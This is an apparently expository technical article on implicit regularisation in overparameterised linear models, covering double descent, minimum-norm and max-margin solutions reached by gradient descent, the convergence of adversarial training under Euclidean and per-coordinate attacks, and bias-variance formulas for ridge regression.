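# Implicit regularisation of overparameterised models and adversarial robustness

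## Perfect fits, penalties and two kinds of test error

An overparameterised model has more adjustable parameters than training examples. It can usually reproduce its training data exactly, including any mistakes, and textbooks long treated that ability as a defect. Many large neural networks nevertheless fit their training data perfectly and still predict well on new data, even when their designers add nothing to restrain the fit. Implicit regularisation is part of the explanation. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and the training algorithm tends to arrive at particular ones even though no term in the training objective favours them. Adversarial robustness is a different property, the ability to keep predicting correctly when somebody alters the inputs slightly to cause an error. A perfect fit that does not increase error on ordinary inputs can greatly increase it on altered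 ones, and most of the theory of why this happens comes from linear models.

### The linear model

The training set has n examples. Example i pairs a label $y_i$ with an input $x_i$, which is a list of d numbers called features. The model has a parameter vector θ with one weight per feature, and it outputs the weighted sum $\langle\theta,x\rangle=\theta_1x_1+\dots+\theta_dx_d$. It therefore has d parameters, and it is overparameterised when d/n exceeds 1.

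In regression the label is a real number and the usual measure of error is the square loss, $(y-\langle\theta,x\rangle)^2$. In classification the label is +1 or −1, the model predicts the sign of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, and training usually minimises the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\langle\theta,x\rangle})$. The product $y\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is the margin of the example, which is positive when the predicted sign is right. As the margin grows, the logistic loss falls towards zero but never reaches it.

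Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly. For regression, this means solving n equations, $\langle\theta,x_i\rangle=y_i$, in d unknowns. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires $d \ge n$, a solution exists for any labels, even random ones. If $d > n$, there are infinitely many solutions. A classifier only has to give each training example a positive margin, which is a weaker condition.

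Explicit regularisation is a deliberate restraint on fitting. The ridge penalty adds the squared Euclidean length of the parameter vector to the training loss:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\langle\theta,x_i\rangle)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty. A positive λ leaves some training error in exchange for a shorter vector. As λ shrinks to zero in the overparameterised case, the estimate approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest vector that fits all the training data. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, and early stopping limits the fit by halting it before the loss reaches its minimum. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues note in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) that, for least squares, early-stopped solutions correspond to ridge estimates with positive λ,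 and gradient descent run to the end reaches the minimum-norm interpolator.

The classical case for such restraints rests on splitting the error in two. Imagine drawing the training set afresh many times and fitting a predictor $\hat f$ each time. At a fixed input x, with true value f*(x),

$$\mathbb E\big(\hat f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2=\big(\mathbb E\hat f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}\hat f(x).$$

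The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much predictions vary from one training set to the next. Noise in the test label adds a constant that no method can remove. A penalty raises the bias and lowers the variance, which can reduce the total error. Suppose a single weight has true value 1, and an unpenalised estimate of it is right on average with variance 1, so its expected squared error is 1. Halving the estimate introduces a squared bias of 1/4 and cuts the variance to 1/4, for a total of 1/2.

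### The old advice, and two observations against it

In the classical view of the bias-variance trade-off, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. Small models miss real structure, large ones fit chance patterns in the sample, and the best size lies in between. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote the corollary from a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman: a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The practical advice was to avoid fitting noise by using a penalty or a smaller model.

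Neural network practitioners had already drifted away from this advice when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the conflict hard to ignore in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one, and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on test images was about 10 per cent, which is chance. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did far better than chance with or without explicit regularisation. The regularisation consisted of weight decay, which is a ridge penalty on a network's weights, and random cropping of the images, which artificially enlarges the training set.

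| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, true labels: crops and weight decay (%) | Weight decay only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 89.05 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 81.22 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | not reported | 53.35 | 52.39 |

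A network that can memorise random labels has enough capacity to memorise real ones too, so limited capacity cannot be the reason it predicts well when trained on real labels. Weight decay cannot be the main reason either, because without cropping it changed test accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted, so they were learning from the remaining signal while memorising the errors.

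Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good prediction. By "not necessary" they meant that accuracy did not collapse without it, though it could still fall substantially. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, switching off all the regularisers lowered test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, a loss of 18 points but still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered a little over three of those points. On CIFAR-10, early stopping offered no visible gain.

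The second observation concerned model size. Belkin and colleagues held the training set fixed and raised the number of parameters past the point where the model could first fit everything. In one experiment they passed 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection through N randomly chosen wave functions, then fitted linear weights to the results by least squares, taking the smallest-norm solution whenever several fitted perfectly. As N grew, test error first followed the familiar U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak at N = 10,000, where the number of features equals the number of examples and the classifier was useless. Beyond the peak, it fell again to below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in random forests and small neural networks. For a network with one hidden layer and ten outputs, trained on 4,000 digits, the threshold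 for a perfect fit was near 40,000 parameters, one for each number the network had to reproduce.

Their explanation is that a richer model can fit the data perfectly in more ways, so the perfect fit with the smallest norm becomes smaller and smoother. At the threshold there are hardly any perfect fits, and the model has to bend sharply to pass through every point. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, going from 40 to 4,000 random features reduced the scaled norm of the fitted coefficients from about 695 to about 159, and the curve became visibly smoother.

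Double descent was observed before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and co-workers saw it in minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data. Opper and co-workers followed with a theoretical result a year later, and Duin published similar curves on real data in 2000. In some of that early work, linear support vector machines, which seek the widest possible margin between the classes, improved steadily with no peak. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the loss as well as on the parameter count.

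Belkin and colleagues argue that most of the field overlooked the peak in test error because people followed the old advice. Statisticians almost always penalised flexible models, and people training networks stopped early. Both habits flatten the peak. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Nakkiran and colleagues also found in 2019 that double descent in deep networks was most prominent when they added label noise, and weaker with early stopping. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) doubt the practical importance of double descent, since studies of how language models improve with size generally show no such peak. Their objection applies only to the peak, and very large models can still fit perfectly and predict well.

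Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces both double descent and the harmless fitting of noise with simple linear models, so neither is peculiar to neural networks, and linear models are a good place to study them. Linear models also allow bias and variance to be calculated separately. This is useful because, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out, a falling test error does not prove that variance is falling, since bias may be dropping faster than variance rises.

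### Test error with and without an adversary

All the test errors so far are instances of standard risk, the expected error on a fresh, unaltered example (X, Y). Robust risk is the expected error when an adversary first changes the input in the worst way within an attack radius ε:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\ell\big(\langle\theta,X\rangle,Y\big),\qquad R_\epsilon(\theta)=\mathbb E\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(\langle\theta,X+\delta\rangle,Y\big).$$

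Here ℓ is the squared error for regression. For classification, it is 1 if the predicted sign is wrong and 0 if it is right. The label Y is fixed while the input changes because we assume that a small change to an input does not change its correct answer. Donhauser and colleagues ensure this by allowing only changes orthogonal to the true parameter vector, which do not change the true output.

The norm in the constraint determines which changes the adversary may make. A Euclidean attack is limited in the total length of the change, whereas a per-coordinate attack may change every feature, such as each pixel of an image, by up to ε.

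For a linear model the worst change has an exact formula. Replacing x by x + δ changes the margin by $y\langle\theta,\delta\rangle$, and the adversary picks δ to make this as negative as possible. The largest value that $\langle\theta,\delta\rangle$ can take when δ has norm at most 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of θ, written $\|\theta\|_*$. Hence

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ y\langle\theta,x+\delta\rangle \;=\; y\langle\theta,x\rangle-\epsilon\|\theta\|_* .$$

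Under a Euclidean attack, the dual norm is also Euclidean. The adversary moves the full distance ε directly against θ, which reduces the margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$. Under a per-coordinate attack, the adversary shifts every feature by ε in whichever direction reduces the margin. Shifting feature j reduces the margin by $\epsilon|\theta_j|$, so the total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute values, $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$.

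An example with three features shows the difference. Let θ = (2, −1, 2), x = (1, 1, 1) and y = +1, so the margin is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. The Euclidean norm of θ is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 and the sum of absolute values is 5. With ε = 0.7, the Euclidean attack lowers the margin by 2.1, to 0.9, and the prediction stays correct. The per-coordinate attack changes x to (0.3, 1.7, 0.3) and lowers the margin by 3.5, to −0.5, which flips the prediction. The vector θ = (3, 0, 0) has the same Euclidean norm and the same margin on this input, but its absolute values sum to only 3, so either attack leaves a margin of 0.9. For a fixed Euclidean norm, spreading weight over more features increases the margin lost to a per-coordinate attack but not to a Euclidean one.

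The gap widens with dimension. If all d weights have size m, the Euclidean attack shifts the model's output by εm√d and the per-coordinate attack shifts it by εmd. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this growth to argue that the way many tiny changes add up in any roughly linear model is enough to explain adversarial examples. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on clean images and 99 per cent on images altered by the per-coordinate attack, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

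The formula also lets one compute robust risk from the margins. A linear classifier fails under attack when the clean margin is at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$. In regression, the worst squared error is $(|y-\langle\theta,x\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$, so the attack increases existing errors and introduces error even where the model fits the clean data exactly.

### Training against the adversary

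Adversarial training puts the attack into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that has since become standard, a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations, and traced its ancestry in robust optimisation back to Abraham Wald. On a training set it reads

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \text{loss}(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

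The inner problem is the adversary's: for the current parameters, find the most damaging version of each training example. The outer problem is the trainer's, who adjusts the parameters to do well on those damaged examples. With a neural network the inner problem has no formula, and Mądry and colleagues approximate it by taking repeated small steps that raise the loss, pulling the input back into the allowed region after each one. With a linear model and the logistic loss, the dual norm solves it outright, and what remains is to minimise the average of

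$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle+\epsilon\|\theta\|_*}\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues warned against mistaking this for a penalty on the norm of θ. The norm is inside the loss, so once an example's margin comfortably exceeds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$, its loss is close to zero and the norm term has almost no effect. A ridge penalty, by contrast, keeps acting however good the fit. If some θ classifies every perturbed training example correctly, scaling it up drives the adversarial loss towards zero. Adversarial training can therefore end in a perfect fit to the perturbed data, which is often possible with enough features.

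By 2021, several papers on linear models had found that the best ridge penalty for standard risk could be zero or negative when d/n was well above 1. If adding parameters already reduces variance, is a penalty still needed? Is the answer the same when an adversary chooses the test inputs?

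## How gradient descent chooses among perfect fits

When d exceeds n, infinitely many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the training algorithm determines which one is reached. With the square loss, gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. With the logistic loss, the parameters never converge, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. This approach is extremely slow, and adversarial training can change the limiting direction.

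### The square loss

Gradient descent with step size η repeats the update

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\langle\theta_t,x_i\rangle\big)\,x_i .$$

The bracketed term is a single number, the current error on example i, so each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to $\theta_t$. If $\theta_0=0$, every later $\theta_t$ is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs. These sums form the span of the data, which has at most n dimensions inside the d-dimensional parameter space.

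If the inputs are linearly independent and the step is small enough, the errors shrink geometrically to zero. The limit $\hat\theta$ therefore fits every example and lies in the span. Only one vector does both, and it is the shortest perfect fit. To see why, take any other interpolator θ′. It gives the same output as $\hat\theta$ on every training input, so the difference $\theta'-\hat\theta$ is orthogonal to every training input, and hence to $\hat\theta$ itself. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

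$$\|\theta'\|_2^2=\|\hat\theta\|_2^2+\|\theta'-\hat\theta\|_2^2 ,$$

which makes θ′ the longer of the two.

For a single example with x = (2, 1) and y = 5, the perfect fits form the line $2\theta_1+\theta_2=5$. Starting from zero, gradient descent can move only along the direction (2, 1). With η = 0.05, it halves the error at each step, passing through (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.75) on its way to (2, 1), which has length 2.24. The vector (2.5, 0) fits equally well but is longer.

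The solution gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. The vector (0, 5) also fits the example, and gradient descent started there would never move, because the error is already zero. In general, the part of $\theta_0$ orthogonal to the data never changes, so gradient descent ends at the interpolator nearest to $\theta_0$.

The ridge penalty leads to the same place as its strength λ goes to zero. At the ridge estimate the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, which means

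$$\lambda\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\langle\hat\theta_\lambda,x_i\rangle\big)\,x_i .$$

For every positive λ, the estimate is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. It is never longer than the minimum-norm interpolator, because if it were, the interpolator would have both a smaller penalty and a smaller training error. Since the estimate's length is bounded, the left-hand side goes to zero as λ does. If the inputs are linearly independent, every error on the right must also go to zero. The limit then fits the data and lies in the span of the inputs, so it is the minimum-norm interpolator.

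In the example, the ridge estimate is 5/(5 + λ) times (2, 1). Setting λ = 5 gives (1, 0.5), the same point gradient descent reaches after one step, and λ = 5/3 gives the point it reaches after two. With many examples, the match between stopping time and penalty is only approximate, because the two methods shrink different directions of the data by different amounts.

### The logistic loss

A data set is linearly separable if some parameter vector gives every training example a positive margin. Linearly independent inputs guarantee this, because some vector then interpolates the ±1 labels and gives every example a margin of 1. No finite vector minimises the logistic loss on separable data, because doubling a separating vector doubles every margin and lowers the loss.

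*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in this situation, gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss to zero while the length of θ diverges. The inner product of the gradient with a separating vector is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient is not zero at any finite θ. Yet gradient descent drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if every margin, and therefore the length of θ, grows without bound.

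The length of θ has no effect on the predicted sign, so what matters is the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|_2$. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,y_ix_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_i\langle\theta_t,x_i\rangle}} .$$

Once the margins are large, the weight $a_i$ is close to e raised to minus the margin. Suppose the current direction of θ gives two examples margins of 1 and 1.5 per unit of θ's length. At length 10, the example with the smaller margin has $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of the other. At length 20, the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, known as support vectors, have appreciable influence. The direction of θ then becomes a sum of their inputs, signed by label, with non-negative weights, which is the property that characterises the max-margin classifier.

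This sketch assumes that the direction converges at all. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does. Let $\hat\theta$ now denote the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, which points in the max-margin direction. Then

$$\theta_t=\hat\theta\,\ln t+\rho_t ,$$

where ln is the natural logarithm and the remainder $\rho_t$ stays bounded for almost every data set. The logarithm has a simple origin. At $\hat\theta\ln t$ the support vectors have margin ln t, so their weights are about 1/t, and adding up steps of size 1/t gives a total that grows like ln t. Because the growing term eventually swamps any fixed starting vector, the limiting direction does not depend on the start, as it does for the square loss.

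A vanishing penalty again leads to the same direction as running gradient descent indefinitely. Soudry and colleagues credit this result to Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, who showed in 2004 that the direction of the penalised logistic solution tends to the max-margin direction as the ridge penalty shrinks to zero. The argument compares weight vectors of the same length R. If the max-margin direction has smallest margin γ, its total loss over the n examples is at most $ne^{-R\gamma}$. A separating direction with a smaller margin γ′ has a loss of at least $\tfrac12e^{-R\gamma'}$. The max-margin direction therefore has the lower loss once R(γ − γ′) exceeds ln(2n). As the penalty shrinks, the best R grows without limit, so this condition is eventually met for any γ′ below γ. At a fixed positive penalty λ, the solution is generally not the max-margin classifier.

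Gradient descent approaches this limit slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, while the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction falls only like 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but the distance only by about half. For rare data sets where a support vector receives zero weight in the limiting sum, Soudry and colleagues prove a slower rate of ln ln t / ln t.

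The growing length also makes the logistic loss on held-out data a poor guide to when to stop training. If the max-margin classifier misclassifies even one held-out example, the loss on that example grows roughly like ln t, even while the number of mistakes falls. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, where an epoch is one pass through the training set, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. They recommend monitoring the error instead.

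### The same question under adversarial training

For a linear model, the attack reduces every margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent on the resulting objective. They used the exponential loss, e raised to minus the margin, which is almost the same as the logistic loss when margins are large. Its advantage is that the attack factors out. If L(θ) is the average loss on the unaltered training data, the adversarial loss is

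$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=e^{\epsilon\|\theta\|_*}\,L(\theta),\qquad \nabla L_{\text{adv}}=e^{\epsilon\|\theta\|_*}\big(\nabla L+\epsilon L(\theta)\,\nabla\|\theta\|_*\big).$$

A gradient step therefore points in the same direction as a step on the clean loss plus a penalty on $\|\theta\|_*$. The penalty's strength is $\varepsilon L(\theta)$, so it shrinks as the clean loss falls.

Whether the penalty fades completely depends on whether the attack radius exceeds a threshold, defined as the largest value that the smallest clean margin can take over vectors with $\|\theta\|_*=1$. Above this threshold, no linear classifier withstands every allowed perturbation of the training set. Li and colleagues show that the adversarial loss then has a single finite minimiser, which also minimises the clean loss plus a fixed positive multiple of $\|\theta\|_*$. Below the threshold, the data are robustly separable,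 meaning that some linear classifier gets every perturbed training example right. The parameters then diverge, as they do on clean data, and the implicit bias of gradient descent again determines their direction.

The robust max-margin direction is the unit vector $\theta$ for which the smallest value of $y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$ is largest. A Euclidean attack reduces the margin of every unit vector by the same amount, ε, so the ranking of directions does not change. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training then converges to the ordinary max-margin direction. Convergence can also be much faster than with clean data. If the attack radius is tuned to the planned number of steps T, the distance to the max-margin direction falls roughly like 1/√T. A radius just below the maximum margin leaves a small robust margin, so the parameters must grow to a much larger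 norm before the loss becomes small, and at a larger norm the support vectors dominate the gradient more strongly.

A per-coordinate attack reduces the margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, which varies between unit vectors, so the robust and ordinary max-margin directions generally differ. Li and colleagues proved convergence to the robust direction. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to descent methods built on other norms.

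The proof by Li and colleagues requires very small steps. Under a per-coordinate attack, the largest permitted step shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of features, according to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026). With 10,000 features, and ignoring constants, the step would be about $10^{-43}$, which is too small to be practical. Feng and Paudice prove that adversarial logistic regression on robustly separable data converges to the robust max-margin direction with any constant step size. They also improve the guaranteed convergence rate from 1/√(ln t) to ln ln t / ln t.

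Their proof splits $\theta_t$ into a component along the robust max-margin direction and a remainder orthogonal to it. The component along that direction grows at least like a multiple of ln t, because at every step some training example has a robust margin small enough to keep the gradient from vanishing too soon. To bound the remainder, they track the distance from $\theta_t$ to a reference point whose loss is known. Since the adversarial loss is convex, each step increases the squared distance by at most a multiple of the difference in loss plus the squared step length, and the squared step lengths have a finite sum. A reference point on the robust max-margin direction limits the remainder to order √(ln t), which gives the older rate. Adding a suitable orthogonal part to the reference point lowers the limit to order ln ln t.

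### Two training examples

Feng and Paudice use a data set of two examples to show that no faster rate is possible in general. The examples are $x_1=(1/2,1/4)$ and $x_2=(1/2,1/2)$, both with label +1, and the attack can change each coordinate by up to 1/4.

For a unit vector (a, b) with non-negative entries, the ordinary margins are a/2 + b/4 for $x_1$ and a/2 + b/2 for $x_2$. The margin of $x_1$ is never larger than that of $x_2$, and it is greatest when the vector points along $x_1$, in the direction (2, 1)/√5. The attack subtracts (a + b)/4 from each margin, leaving a/4 for $x_1$ and (a + b)/4 for $x_2$. The smaller margin is now a/4, which is greatest at (1, 0). The second feature of $x_1$ equals the attack radius, so the adversary can erase it, and putting weight on that feature no longer increases the margin of $x_1$.

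On this data set, adversarial training from zero makes both weights positive at the first step and keeps them positive. From then on, the adversary always presents the perturbed inputs (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), and the weights follow

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\frac{\eta}{4}(a_1+a_2),\qquad \theta_2\leftarrow\theta_2+\frac{\eta}{4}a_2,$$

$$a_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_1/4}},\qquad a_2=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_1+\theta_2)/4}} .$$

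The weight $\theta_1$ grows like 4 ln t, by the same reasoning as in ordinary training. Substituting this into $a_2$ gives roughly $e^{-\theta_2/4}/t$. Therefore $e^{\theta_2/4}$ grows by an amount proportional to 1/t at each step, so it grows like ln t, and $\theta_2$ grows like 4 ln ln t. Both weights grow forever, and the direction approaches (1, 0) only because $\theta_2$ grows more slowly. Its distance from (1, 0) is close to $\theta_2/\theta_1$, or ln ln t / ln t.

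After a million steps, ln t is 13.8 and ln ln t is 2.63, which gives a distance of about 0.19. This estimate ignores constants that depend on the step size, but solving the recursion approximately for η = 1 gives 0.20. A trillion steps would reduce the estimate only to 0.12, and reaching 0.05 would take about $10^{39}$ steps.

| Direction | Smallest clean margin | Smallest robust margin | Sum of absolute weights |
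|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max-margin, (0.89, 0.45) | 0.559 | 0.224 | 1.34 |
| Estimate after a million adversarial steps, (0.98, 0.19) | 0.538 | 0.246 | 1.17 |
| Robust max-margin, (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.00 |

By then the smallest robust margin on the training set is within 2 per cent of its maximum, so stopping short of the limit reduces the margin only slightly on these two examples. It can reduce the margin more on new inputs, because the sum of absolute weights, and with it the margin lost to the attack, is still 17 per cent above its limiting value. No practical run here reaches the classifier that the limit theorem describes, and the classifier a user gets depends on when training stops.

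The ln ln t factor appears because the second feature of $x_1$ exactly equals the attack radius. If that feature were 0.24 instead of 0.25, $\theta_2$ would eventually level off near 12.4 and the distance would fall like 1/ln t. The example proves that the general rate cannot be improved, but even at the faster 1/ln t rate, a million steps are too few to treat the result as the limit.

### A loss that never settles into a steady fall

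Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that in ordinary logistic regression on separable data, large steps can make the training loss rise and fall at first, but it eventually falls at every step. They also showed that a step size proportional to the planned number of steps T can bring the loss down to about 1/T². Both guarantees fail under a per-coordinate attack. For any constant step size, Feng and Paudice construct robustly separable data on which the adversarial loss rises at infinitely many steps.

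The data set has a single example. One feature equals 2, and a huge number of others have the same tiny value, smaller than the attack radius. The robust max-margin direction puts all its weight on the large feature. If a tiny feature has a positive weight, the adversary more than cancels the feature, and the next gradient step pushes the weight below zero. If the weight is negative, the next step pushes it back up. These weights keep crossing zero, and each step away from zero increases $\|\theta\|_1$, which strengthens the attack. With enough tiny features, the combined increase repeatedly outweighs the progress made on the large feature.

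Despite these rises, the adversarial loss still tends to zero on any fixed robustly separable data set, at a rate of 1/t up to logarithmic factors. But no convergence guarantee covers all data sets at once. For every number of steps T above 64/ε, with ε below 2, there is a data set on which the loss at step T is still above a positive constant, whatever the step size. The construction is extreme, though, because it uses $16T^4+1$ features. For ε = 1 and T = 65, that is about 286 million features, and the constant in the proof is only about 0.005.

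A rise in the adversarial training loss is therefore not in itself a reason to stop. The loss can also be tiny before the direction has converged. In the two-example problem with η = 1, the loss after a million steps is of order $10^{-5}$, but the direction is still about 0.2 from its limit. Choosing when to stop requires an estimate of robust risk on held-out data.

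## Why variance falls as parameters are added, and when a ridge penalty still pays

With the square loss, gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. Its prediction error depends on how much of the true signal it recovers and how much label noise it fits. When the features are independent, short formulas for both quantities show that adding parameters lowers the variance while raising the bias, and that a tuned ridge penalty reduces standard risk whenever the labels are noisy. When the features have unequal variance, the best penalty can be zero or negative.

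### The risk of the minimum-norm interpolator

Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The labels are $y_i=\langle\theta^*,x_i\rangle+\varepsilon_i$, where the true vector θ* has length 1 and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean 0 and variance σ². Let g = d/n. The standard risk of a vector θ, excluding the unpredictable noise in the test label, is $\|\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$. A model that always predicts zero has risk 1.

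The minimum-norm interpolator depends linearly on the labels, so it is the sum of a fit to the signal and a fit to the noise. Without noise, θ* fits the data, and the shortest vector that also does so is the projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs. That span is a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so on average the projection contains a share n/d of the squared length of θ*. The squared bias is the remaining share, 1 − n/d = 1 − 1/g.

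To fit the noise, the interpolator has to add $\varepsilon_i$ to its output on example i without changing its output on the other n − 1 examples. The shortest vector that does this points along $x_i^\perp$, the part of $x_i$ orthogonal to all the other training inputs, and has length $|\varepsilon_i|/\|x_i^\perp\|_2$. The noise terms are independent, so the expected squared lengths add up:

$$\text{variance}=\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\frac{1}{\|x_i^\perp\|_2^2}=\frac{\sigma^2n}{d-n-1}\;\to\;\frac{\sigma^2}{g-1}.$$

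The middle step holds because $x_i^\perp$ is a Gaussian vector in the d − n + 1 dimensions orthogonal to the other inputs, so the reciprocal of its squared length has mean 1/(d − n − 1). In the limit, n and d grow at a fixed ratio g.

This calculation explains the peak at g = 1. When d is barely above n, each input lies almost entirely in the span of the others, so the model needs very large weights to fit the noise in one label without disturbing its fit to the other labels. With 100 examples, the variance is 100σ² for 102 features, about σ² for 200, and about 0.11σ² for 1,000. Adding features increases the part of each input that is orthogonal to the others, so a shorter weight vector can fit the same noise and adds less error on new inputs.

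Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove these limits for independent features in general, under a mild condition on how often extreme values occur:

$$R=\frac{\sigma^2g}{1-g}\ \ (g<1),\qquad R=\Big(1-\frac1g\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{g-1}\ \ (g>1).$$

Below g = 1 the bias is zero, and the variance grows without limit as g approaches 1. As g increases beyond 1, the bias rises towards 1 and the variance falls towards 0. If σ² = 0.2, the interpolator does better than always predicting zero once g exceeds 1.25. Its risk reaches a minimum of 0.694 near g = 1.81 and then rises towards 1. If σ² is 1 or more, the interpolator never does better than predicting zero.

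The climb occurs because the interpolator shrinks as its variance falls. Hastie and colleagues also find that its squared length tends to 1/g + σ²/(g − 1). For σ² = 0.2, that is 0.70 at g = 2 and 0.12 at g = 10, although the true vector has length 1 in both cases. The interpolator still fits every training label exactly, but its predictions on new inputs shrink towards zero. Overparameterisation here acts like a penalty, with its strength set by the number of features.

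### Adding a ridge penalty

The effect of a ridge penalty is easiest to calculate one direction at a time. The matrix $\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ has d orthogonal eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue s is the average squared component of the training inputs along its eigenvector. When d exceeds n, d − n of the eigenvalues are zero, because the data do not extend in those directions at all. Along a direction with eigenvalue s, ridge regression recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the true weight and misses λ/(s + λ). On average each direction holds 1/d of the squared signal, so its contribution to the risk is

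$$\frac1d\cdot\frac{\lambda^2}{(s+\lambda)^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{s}{(s+\lambda)^2}.$$

Adding up all d directions requires the distribution of the eigenvalues. For independent features it approaches a fixed shape, the Marchenko–Pastur law. For g above 1, this law puts a share 1 − 1/g of the eigenvalues at zero and spreads the rest between (√g − 1)² and (√g + 1)². All the formula needs from it is the Stieltjes transform m, which at −λ is the average of 1/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues:

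$$m(-\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(1-g+\lambda)^2+4g\lambda}-(1-g+\lambda)}{2g\lambda}.$$

The derivative m′(−λ) is the average of 1/(s + λ)². Since s/(s + λ)² equals 1/(s + λ) minus λ/(s + λ)², the sum over directions becomes

$$R_\lambda=\lambda^2m'(-\lambda)+\sigma^2g\,\big(m(-\lambda)-\lambda m'(-\lambda)\big),$$

where the first term is the squared bias and the second the variance.

The derivative of one direction's contribution with respect to λ is a positive multiple of s(λ/d − σ²/n), which is zero at λ = σ²d/n = σ²g whatever the value of s. The same penalty is therefore best for every direction. At this value the risk simplifies to σ²g m(−σ²g). The best penalty is positive whenever there is noise, and it grows with the number of features. If θ* has length r instead of 1, the best λ is σ²g/r².

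At g = 2 and σ² = 0.2, the best penalty is 0.4. The square root in m is √(0.36 + 3.2) = 1.887, so m(−0.4) = (1.887 + 0.6)/1.6 = 1.554 and the risk is 0.4 × 1.554 = 0.622. The interpolator's risk is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.700. The same calculation at other ratios gives the following values.

| d/n | Interpolator: squared bias | Variance | Risk | Best λ | Ridge: squared bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
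| 1.1 | 0.091 | 2.000 | 2.091 | 0.22 | 0.262 | 0.134 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.40 | 0.542 | 0.080 | 0.622 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.850 | 1.00 | 0.809 | 0.030 | 0.839 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.022 | 0.922 | 2.00 | 0.903 | 0.014 | 0.918 |

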